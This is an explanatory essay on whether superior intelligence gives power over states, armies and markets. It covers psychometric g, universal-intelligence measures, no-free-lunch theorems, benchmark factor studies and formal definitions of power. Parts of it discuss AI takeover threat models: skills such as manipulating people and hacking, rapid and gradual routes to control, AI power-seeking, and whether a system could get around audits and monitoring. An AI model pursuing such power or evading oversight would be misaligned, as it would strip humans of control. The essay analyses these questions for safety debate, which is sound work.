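# Intelligence, brute force and institutions: whether greater intelligence brings power over large human systems

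## The question and the words it turns on

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether greater intelligence brings power over large human systems such as states, armies and markets. Many arguments for the danger of advanced AI assume that it does. On this view, a machine that thought far better than any person could get its way against people in general, whatever they did to stop it. Others think that better thinking wins at chess and helps enormously in physics, but is much less useful against millions of people who have their own interests and weapons and are not inclined to listen. Some of the disagreement is about historical and technical facts, but a fair amount of it arises because "intelligence" has two meanings that are easy to swap in mid-argument.

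During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public-health experts had government agencies, universities and a great deal of computing power behind them, but many people ignored their requests to wear a mask. Adam Elkus, in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), treats this as a test of what intelligence can do against a crowd. He likens the public-health community to a superintelligence, a machine that greatly outdoes the best human minds, in the amount of information it could process. He adds that asking people to wear a mask is trivial compared with asking them to surrender the planet.

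The comparison is loose. Elkus grants that the public-health community was not a single mind and might have struggled to present a unified message even in the best conditions, though he thinks a scattered set of AI systems would have the same trouble. The episode also shows only that a certain amount of expertise was not enough. The experts understood policy but, by Elkus's account, could not predict and control how the public as a whole would respond to it. Perhaps a much greater intelligence could, or perhaps nothing could, and the two views differ on this point.

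### Definitions

*Intelligence as reasoning* is skill at abstract thought, learning and problem-solving, roughly what tests of reasoning measure. A schoolchild uses it to solve an unfamiliar geometry problem. *Intelligence as goal achievement* is the ability to reach one's goals across a wide range of situations. Someone who arrives in a foreign town knowing nobody and has a job, a flat and a doctor a month later has a lot of this ability, whatever her exam results. In a May 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that the second sense comes close to defining intelligence as power, while the most powerful people are not unusually intelligent in the first sense.

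*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including by getting other people to act. A head teacher who closes a school for snow with one text message has power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which emphasizes tools and technology. Patel means the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate with one person. An engineer with a bulldozer and a president signing an order both have power under the broad definition, but they got it in different ways, and one way might be much easier for a machine than the other.

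*Brute force* means relying on greater numbers, material resources, physical coercion or persistence rather than better planning. Eight people who lift a car out of a ditch are using brute force. Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, uses the phrase this way in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, when he imagines Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein would have to grab the cat. His knowledge of physics would not help him, and the cat would have a fair chance of resisting him.

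Computer scientists use "brute force" differently, to mean trying every possibility until one works, as when a program runs through all 10,000 codes of a four-digit lock. This is a crude way of solving a problem, not a form of coercion. The two meanings are most likely to be confused in chess. A chess program may search an immense number of positions, but it starts with no extra pieces and cannot use physical force against its opponent, so it wins without brute force in the sense that applies to armies and crowds.

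An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules that coordinates many people, such as a state, firm, market, court or bureaucracy. A public library is a small example, and it keeps lending books after all its original librarians have retired. People also dispute whether an institution is itself intelligent or is an unintelligent system with intelligent people in it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its standard meaning, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The nearest everyday example is a pocket calculator, which outdoes everybody at arithmetic but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead over the best surgeon, negotiator and programmer at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea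 to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

In the passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom imagines a machine that first matches an individual human, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and later still far exceeds it. A machine could therefore beat every living expert in that expert's own field and still fall well short of humanity's combined capability. Only the claim that a machine is smarter than all humans combined, not the weaker claim that it is smarter than any one of them, compares it with humanity as a whole, which it would have to defeat.

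### The power argument

The argument for danger runs like this:

1. Intelligence is one general quantity, of which a mind can have more or less.
2. More of it brings more power.
3. This holds against large human systems as well as against individuals.
4. So a superintelligence could prevail over humanity.

The middle steps often get little attention. Ceglowski reconstructs Bostrom's case in six premises, which concern whether thinking minds exist, whether a brain is ordinary matter, how large the space of possible minds is, how much faster hardware can get, how quickly an electronic mind would run and whether it would want to improve itself. None of them is about power. The machine starts persuading people to give it factories and an internet connection only in the conclusion. Ceglowski is a critic, and his summary is mocking. Bostrom did say something about how an AI would gain power, and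 Ceglowski reports his list of six skills that a machine would need for a takeover. It would have to be very good at making itself smarter, planning, manipulating people, breaking into computers, inventing new technology and producing wealth. But the list doesn't show how much each skill would help a machine against a government.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, base much of their confidence on a comparison with games. According to the book's abstract, superintelligences would crush humanity as easily as modern programs crush the best human chess players. Adler, in a review of the book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares see no need to say how the defeat would happen because they distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, a novice playing Stockfish,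 a leading chess program, can be quite sure of losing without being able to guess its moves. By this reasoning, asking for the exact steps of an AI takeover is asking for the wrong kind of prediction.

That reply works if conflict with humanity resembles chess in the relevant respects. In chess, both players begin with equal forces, the rules never change, and a modest edge in skill turns quite reliably into a win. An AI system at the start of a conflict would have few resources, and its opponents would have nearly all of them. A strong chess program can beat a weak player even after giving away a rook, so a large edge in skill can make up for some lost material. Defending premise 3 requires showing how large a disadvantage skill can overcome outside a game, and the chess comparison assumes the answer.

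The argument also has a logical gap. Even if every gain in intelligence brings some gain in power, including power against a state, the gains might be small or diminishing. A machine could then be more powerful than any individual who ever lived and still lose to a middling government. The conclusion requires a strong form of premise 3, in which the gains against large human systems add up to more power than those systems can muster, at a level of intelligence that somebody could build.

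Defenders have ways of closing this gap that rely less on raw cleverness. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (the "x" is for "existential", a threat to humanity's survival or its future) distinguishes two routes to control. In the rapid one, superhuman AI destroys humanity through extreme skill at technology or scheming, or through destructive ideas only mildly beyond human reach. In the gradual one, AI systems accumulate power and resources until they control the future, without any single contest of intelligence deciding the outcome. Copying helps on either route. As Hogarth sums up the book's reasoning in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, software can be duplicated, so a population of superintelligent machines could grow very fast. Firms or nations of machines might also become far larger than human ones, because dealings among their members would cost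 less. If so, humans would not keep their advantage in numbers, and the power argument would be partly about brute force, with intelligence as the way to get it.

### The limits argument

The opposing case is more a set of denials than a single argument, and its proponents do not all deny the same thing.

Some reject premise 1, the claim that intelligence is one general quantity. Ceglowski doubts that anyone can say whether intelligence can be maximised, and suggests that the human level might be a trade-off, so that a cleverer being would be worse off in some other way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still take intelligence to mean the ability to achieve goals, but argue that this yields no single scale, because there are very many goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weigh them against each other. They expect AI to be "strange", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others.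 A system that was hopeless at folding laundry and superhuman at breaking into computers would show that minds can't all be ranked on a single scale, but it could still be extremely dangerous. Someone who gives up premise 1 can restate the rest of the power argument in terms of particular abilities, but must then say which abilities matter and whether one system would have them together.

Ceglowski uses another example to dispute premise 2, that more intelligence brings more power. Stephen Hawking is far more intelligent than his cat, but he cannot get it into the carrier if it refuses to go. Ceglowski assumes here that man and cat can be ranked by intelligence, but denies that the ranking determines who gets his way. Patel makes a related point about people. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, and that Trump's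 brain on its own has little to do with it. Patel does not extend this to groups. He thinks smarter societies do better, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". The outcome he expects may therefore distribute power in much the same way as the lone mastermind he rejects.

Someone could also accept that intelligence is general and usually helps, but deny premise 3, that it helps against large human systems. A gifted fraudster may be able to fool any one clerk at the tax office and still be unable to abolish income tax. Elkus argues along these lines. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe the resistance a plan meets from the world, and especially from other people. He writes that his objections do not "decisively refute" the stories of machine takeover, but he thinks they show that those stories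 are bad science fiction, in which human folly only ever helps the machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that intelligence is not well defined on a one-dimensional scale, that humans owe their power to technology more than to their brains, and that AI systems should be compared with people who work with AI, not people without it. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. This last claim would hold even if they were wrong about the scale, because a perfectly general intelligence could still need a permit, a factory or somebody's signature.

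### Who has argued what

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known advocates of the power argument, Bostrom through his 2014 book and Yudkowsky most recently through his book with Nate Soares. Ceglowski answered Bostrom in October 2016, mostly through jokes that also make arguments. Elkus followed in the summer of 2023, after large language models had made AI takeover a public fear, and Narayanan and Kapoor in April 2025. By May 2026 the debate had reached general journalism. That month, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is "normal" and called this the fundamental question. Patel's essay appeared the same month, as did *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), which objects to writers who treat advanced AI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind.

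### What depends on the answer

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If somebody builds one and the power argument is sound, it could do almost unlimited damage. Ordinary safeguards would offer little protection, since a system able to outmanoeuvre a state could presumably get past an auditor too, so nearly everything would depend on giving it the right goals beforehand. If premise 3 is false, a misaligned AI looks more like a corrupt official or a rogue trader. It might do terrible harm, but it would face courts, rivals and police forces that have some record of stopping such people.

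Narayanan and Kapoor describe a choice between two places to intervene. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to humans losing control of them. Both writers accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have little hope of keeping very capable systems from becoming powerful, and so concentrate on alignment, the effort to ensure that a powerful system does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They propose mostly familiar methods: audits, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and the rule of "least privilege" from computer security, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. In their later guide, they say that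 this kind of control, without alignment, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

That confidence depends on denying that a capable system could talk, buy or hack its way around the people who run the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This excludes the institutions that hold most of the world's means of coercion.

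## Whether intelligence is one quantity

The best support for premise 1 of the power argument, that intelligence is one general quantity, comes from how people score on different tests. Those who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a single underlying ability, which he called g, for general intelligence. The pattern is well established. Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores, and that general factors from separately built sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95. Psychologists agree much less about what causes the pattern. They have also looked for a general factor in mice and in groups of people working together.

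### The general factor in people

When two tests correlate 0.5, people who score well above average on one typically score about half as far above average on the other. Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles all correlate 0.5 with each other. If the scores are put on a common scale, so that each test has a variance (a measure of how much people differ) of 1, the three variances add up to 3.

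Adding each person's three test scores with equal weights gives a combined score with a variance of 6. Each test contributes 1, and the correlations between tests contribute another 3 (six ordered pairs at 0.5 each). To make this comparable with a single test, the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, which divides the variance by 3 and leaves 2. This one dimension therefore accounts for two thirds of the tests' total variance of 3, and no other weighting would account for more. It is called the first principal component. Factor analysis in the strict sense removes whatever is peculiar to each test before extracting the common dimension, but the idea is much the same.

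If k tests all correlate r with each other, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Even three uncorrelated tests would give a first component with a third of the variance, so a large percentage from a few tests is less impressive than it sounds.

Quite different mechanisms can produce exactly these numbers, so finding two thirds of the variance in one dimension does not show that there is a single cause. One possibility is Spearman's, in which everyone has some amount of g, half the variance in each test comes from it, and the other half comes from something specific to the test. Any two tests then correlate at 0.5.

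Godfrey Thomson proposed a different explanation in 1916. If the mind contained a thousand small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so they would again correlate about 0.5. The tests would correlate because they drew on some of the same abilities, even though the model contains no general ability.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a third explanation, that abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well, for example, learns more from an arithmetic book. In a simple case with three abilities, each has a natural limit, and the limits are unrelated and vary equally across people. If each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the level of each of the other two, every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. An adult population would then show a strong general factor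 even though nobody was born with one.

These accounts predict different results from attempts to raise intelligence. If Spearman was right, raising a single general capacity would improve performance on everything. If Thomson was right, practice on one test helps with another only to the extent that the two overlap. On the mutual-growth account, gains in one ability spread to others through development, perhaps slowly. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. The power argument depends on something close to such a capacity, or at least on some process that makes many abilities rise together, and test scores alone cannot establish either.

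Even a real, causal g would only explain differences among the people who took the tests. François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes this point by analogy in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws would presumably correlate, and a factor analyst would find a general factor of physical fitness, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks that human minds are specialised in the same way. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route.

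### A scale for every possible mind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without any reference to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin from intelligence as goal achievement and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), the result, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
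- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Guessing how many heads will come up when two coins land is a simple one.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", a computer able to run any program.

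The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They justify favouring simple ones with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58.

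Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher. Nobody can calculate either score exactly, because K is not computable and researchers can only approximate it.

The formula does give a single number, then, but that number is a poor measure of power. A world with governments and armies takes a great many bits to describe, at least if they are described in any detail, so it would carry very little weight in the sum. A machine that was brilliant at overthrowing governments and hopeless at everything else would score about as badly as Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter also accept that the intelligent choice may not be the successful one. In one of their examples, a questioner gives the player $10 for each yes but shoots the player for saying yes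 in the thirteenth round, so a player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive.

Hutter later helped expose a serious flaw in the measure, because an agent's score depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. *Universal Intelligence* had noted that changing the machine alters the length K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But the weights halve with every bit, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable rule of behaviour, one can construct a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on a particular world. An agent in that world receives ordinary rewards as long as it follows the rule, and no rewards ever again once it breaks it. With a suitable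 machine of this kind, an agent that follows the rule can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the rule is "do nothing". The ideal agent for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine raises the same problem, because the standard still has to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

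Leike and Hutter also rule out a safer comparison that a defender might use, which calls one agent more intelligent only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They prove that no agent beats another in this sense, because for any two agents that earn different rewards somewhere, there is an environment that rewards the apparently worse one and punishes the other.

### No free lunch

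The best-known argument against general intelligence in the widest sense is the no-free-lunch theorem. It considers every possible way of assigning values from a finite set to a finite set of points. A search algorithm examines the points one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the values it has found to choose the next point. If every assignment counts equally, all search algorithms perform the same on average, after any number of steps and by any measure of performance based on the values found.

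In a small example, three closed boxes may each contain a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Somebody opens the first box and finds a coin, which leaves four. Each unopened box contains a coin in two of those four, so no way of continuing is better than another.

A similar theorem holds for learning from examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that every learner gets exactly 50 percent of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of sorting cases into two classes. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, compares a scientist who picks the method that did best on held-out data with one who picks the method that did worst. The two scientists do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems.

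The usual reply is that our world is not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Giving every assignment equal weight means assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates this with the color of the sky. Under that assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be just as likely to be green as blue.

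Wolpert uses the assumption that the world is uniform as a tool for comparing algorithms, and doesn't believe it himself. But he insists that saying "the world is not uniform" doesn't justify any particular method. An algorithm does well to the extent that it suits the problems it meets, so anyone who recommends one should explain what those problems are like. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* attempts this, arguing that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well.

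Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem to argue against the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think humans seem general only because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, they call Magnus Carlsen the greatest human chess player, but say he is not good at chess by the standard of what computers can do. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none left for each one, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it.

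The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in December 2025 by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he calls brains general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

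They are right about the sliver, but it matters more to the definition of AGI than to the argument about power. A struggle between a machine and a government would take place in one world, with regular physics, a few thousand languages and people whose habits are at least partly predictable, so the machine would not need to be good at random problems. The argument from scarcity is stronger because it applies to real budgets. Still, a developer could give one system many specialised parts, as a hospital employs surgeons and anaesthetists, and the comparison would then be between whole organisations. Goldfeder and colleagues also hold that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.

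### Skill and the speed of learning it

Chollet draws a more constructive lesson from the no free lunch theorem. He measures intelligence within a chosen range of tasks, and he thinks Legg and Hutter were wrong to seek an absolute scale. For AI he chooses tasks that matter to people, since that is the only range anyone can study meaningfully at present. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

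Chollet separates intelligence from skill because a program with enough training data or built-in knowledge can get very good at a task its makers knew about in advance without being able to adapt to anything else. He therefore corrects for prior knowledge, for experience, and for "generalization difficulty", which measures how far new cases differ from the practice cases. To define it, he takes the shortest program that would perform well enough on the new cases and asks what fraction of it somebody would still have to supply if they already had the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice cases. The fraction is zero if the practice solution already works on the new cases, and close to one if practice was almost useless.

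This makes intelligence a quantity again, but only relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet acknowledges that the value of one range over another is subjective. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

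Chollet's definition also fits the power argument imperfectly, because a system that learned to break into computers from a billion examples would be unintelligent in his sense but could still break into them. Learning speed matters when the other side can change the task. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers had reworked it. Governments can change the task by closing a bank account, switching off a data centre or rewriting a law, and a system that had only accumulated skills might not cope. Chollet sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn more efficiently than people do.

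### General factors in AI models

Researchers have recently begun to analyse AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) as they would people's test scores. In an early study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found several distinct factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest of these, comprehension, correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. It also correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Size is a plausible common cause of these abilities, and nobody has identified a comparable one in humans.

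Later studies with more models tend to support a single dimension. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), analysed 12 tests and attributed 65.6 percent of the variance to a general factor. But a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly, and they needed an additional factor for knowledge and for reading and writing. By Krakauer's account, they tested 591 models and preferred the term general "achievement" because they found little evidence of the ability to solve novel problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It also criticises the benchmarks on the basis of this result, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

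In Krakauer's own analysis, the first component is even larger, accounting for 90 percent of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Five unrelated tests would give 20 percent. Part of this reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to do better on every benchmark. Release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each one. When Krakauer removes this trend, the first component falls to 77 percent. The remaining correlation could come from overlapping training text and from developers tuning their models to do well on known benchmarks, rather than from a shared ability to reason.

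The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. On four benchmarks, he finds that the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group has only four models, which can vary in at most three independent dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance and would usually account for much more by chance. When Krakauer adds models one by one to a growing pool, the first component stays above 90 percent. He says the later group is too small to confirm a second factor.

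Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes further than any of these studies and gives each model one number. On its Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The company's later model GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The method comes from educational testing. Epoch assigns each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. This assumes that all the benchmarks depend on the same capability, so a model with a higher number should do better on every benchmark. Under this method, exceptions count as noise or a poor fit.

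Where one dimension accounts for three quarters of the variance, a single score is a reasonable summary. It lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, which is useful because developers stop reporting a benchmark once all models score close to full marks. But the scale has no natural zero, so a rise from 150 to 167 does not mean 11 percent more intelligence. A 17-point rise also has no fixed meaning for tasks outside the benchmarks.

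The abilities summarised by a single score are uneven. In one of Krakauer's comparisons, scores on a coding benchmark had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a difficult test of general knowledge. After removing the general factor, he also finds that models that do unexpectedly well on school arithmetic problems tend to do unexpectedly badly on doctoral-level science, with a correlation of −0.80. Subtracting a common average from five scores forces the remainders to correlate at around −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average is −0.24, so the general tendency towards negative correlations is an artefact. The −0.80 correlation is much stronger than that, and probably reflects a real difference between kinds of model.

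Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that current models are strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning keeps getting more general, but that they still cannot learn from experience, according to The Decoder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange" intelligence fits this pattern. The pattern is compatible with a general factor, because a factor describes how models differ from each other, and a weakness they all share is not a difference between them.

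### Whether training can raise it

Developers train models on tasks that can be graded, because they cannot train them on intelligence itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored better more likely. This works well for mathematics problems with known answers and for code that can be tested, but not for a diplomatic strategy that might take six years to show results.

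People disagree about whether the gains from such tasks spread to others. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi argues that they will not spread far. He draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 things that he thinks general intelligence requires, including symbols that connect to things in the world, participation in institutions, and the ability to reason about other people's incentives. He claims that none of these reduces to any other, so progress on one does not automatically bring progress on the rest, and no single advance in design can produce AGI.

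Bakshi's philosophical argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He borrows from Jerry Fodor, who argued that the concepts of economics or psychology cannot be translated into those of physics. But two things can improve together even if neither can be defined in terms of the other. Rowing, for example, improves both lung capacity and muscle strength. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger models or more training would improve performance on several of the 23 requirements at once, and Bakshi acknowledges that some of them may turn out to be reducible. He also offers five predictions and specifies what would refute them.

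His empirical evidence casts more doubt on the idea that gains spread to other tasks by themselves. He cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement training produced large gains on tasks like those in training, but that these carried over inconsistently to other tasks and often vanished. He also cites Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), who found models that passed tests on the definition of a concept while representing it incoherently. Bakshi reports mixed results on the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, which any manipulator of institutions would need. GPT-4 models matched or exceeded adults on most standard tests, but other researchers saw performance drop substantially when they reworded the questions to expose errors.

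There is also evidence that intelligence is one quantity. Vinyals reports that reasoning keeps getting more general, and benchmark scores correlate strongly even after Krakauer removes the effect of time. Models would hardly have improved so evenly if training on one thing helped with nothing else, although developers may have trained them on everything. The correlations also cover only scored tasks. Krakauer's five benchmarks include nothing like holding a coalition government together for a year, which has no set of correct answers to score against.

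## Whether more intelligence brings more power

Anyone who defends premise 2 has to decide which kind of intelligence is supposed to bring power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as goal achievement, and being asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Premise 2 would then be true by definition, and nothing about machines would follow from it. If intelligence means skill at reasoning, the premise is no longer true by definition, but the most powerful people are not the best reasoners. Patel suspects that this skill correlates with extreme power even less than height does.

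The first half of this dilemma counts a person's position as part of his ability. Stalin got his way because he controlled a party, a secret police force and an army. If he had been moved at fifty to a foreign town where nobody knew him, he would have lost nearly all his power while remaining just as intelligent. A fair test of intelligence as goal achievement would give everyone the same starting position and compare what they achieved, and premise 2 could turn out to be false under that test. Stalin might have done well, since he was a cobbler's son who defeated several more admired revolutionaries. But he is also the one who won, and his firing squads may have killed a number of equally able men.

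The second half needs a measure of how strongly power and reasoning ability go together, because even a fairly strong link would leave the most powerful people well short of the most intelligent. Suppose the two correlate 0.5 and both follow the usual bell curve. Someone who is one in a million for power is then about 4.75 standard deviations above average (about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average). That person's expected intelligence is half as far above average, at about 2.4 standard deviations, and roughly one person in a hundred exceeds that level. In a country with 50 million adults, that is more than 400,000 people. We would therefore expect Patel's remark that "the physicists are not running the world" to hold whether the correlation was 0.5 or 0.1.

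He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he says developers currently make models smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and he doubts that this kind of improvement has much to do with power. He also thinks games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning and very little else, have given people the wrong intuitions.

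### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to keep capable systems from gaining power depends on a similar separation. The commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes this as central to their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, after a long series of further steps. Passing the bar exam, for example, does not give a model a lawyer's influence. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan says in slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

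In the slides, Narayanan also sorts tasks by what limits human performance. In chess, the limit is computation, so a faster calculator wins. He thinks the limit in writing is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge. He claims that most tasks are not like chess. If he is right, capability would still bring power, but only in the minority of activities where people are limited by how fast they can think. However, the classification is a thesis, and he gives only one example of each kind. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the larger argument because effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual.

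Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a useful definition of power that mentions neither intelligence nor anyone's particular goals. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance selects one with a known probability, and every path ends in an outcome. Once the agent has settled what it would do at each choice, the tree fixes a probability for every outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, so one situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

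A doctor might have two drugs, each of which cures a different half of all patients, and be able to give each patient only one. By withholding treatment or prescribing at random, she can make the chance of a cure anything from zero to one half. A blood test that identifies the right drug would let her raise that chance to certainty. The test increases her power whether she wants to help the patient or harm them. But if she has only one of the drugs, the test doesn't widen the range, and the best chance she can offer is still one half.

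Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement much like the blood test, as a way for an agent to extract more information from the evidence it already has. He argues that free information never takes a lottery away, because the agent can always ignore it. This gives some support to premise 2, since better thinking, when it is free, cannot make an agent less powerful in this sense. It may not make the agent more powerful either, and how much power it adds depends on the options available to the agent.

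Tarsney asks whether an AI would seek power even if nobody knew what it wanted. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals, where no outcome is favoured in advance, and asks which of two situations it would pick. If one situation offers every lottery over outcomes that the other offers, and more, the agent is more likely than not to pick it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for someone who acquires a lot of money, the agent is almost certain to pick it. Two looser definitions of power let him swap outcomes when comparing situations, so that controlling the weather in Kent could count as the same amount of power as controlling it in Sussex. These definitions give weaker predictions but rank more pairs of situations.

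No definition of this kind can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent will prefer. Tarsney's proof uses an example with four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid a particular disaster is certain to avoid it in the first situation but has a one-in-six chance of suffering it in the second. An agent that only wants a particular prize has a one-in-three chance of getting it in the first and an even chance in the second. The two agents prefer different situations, so no single ranking of the situations by power can predict both preferences.

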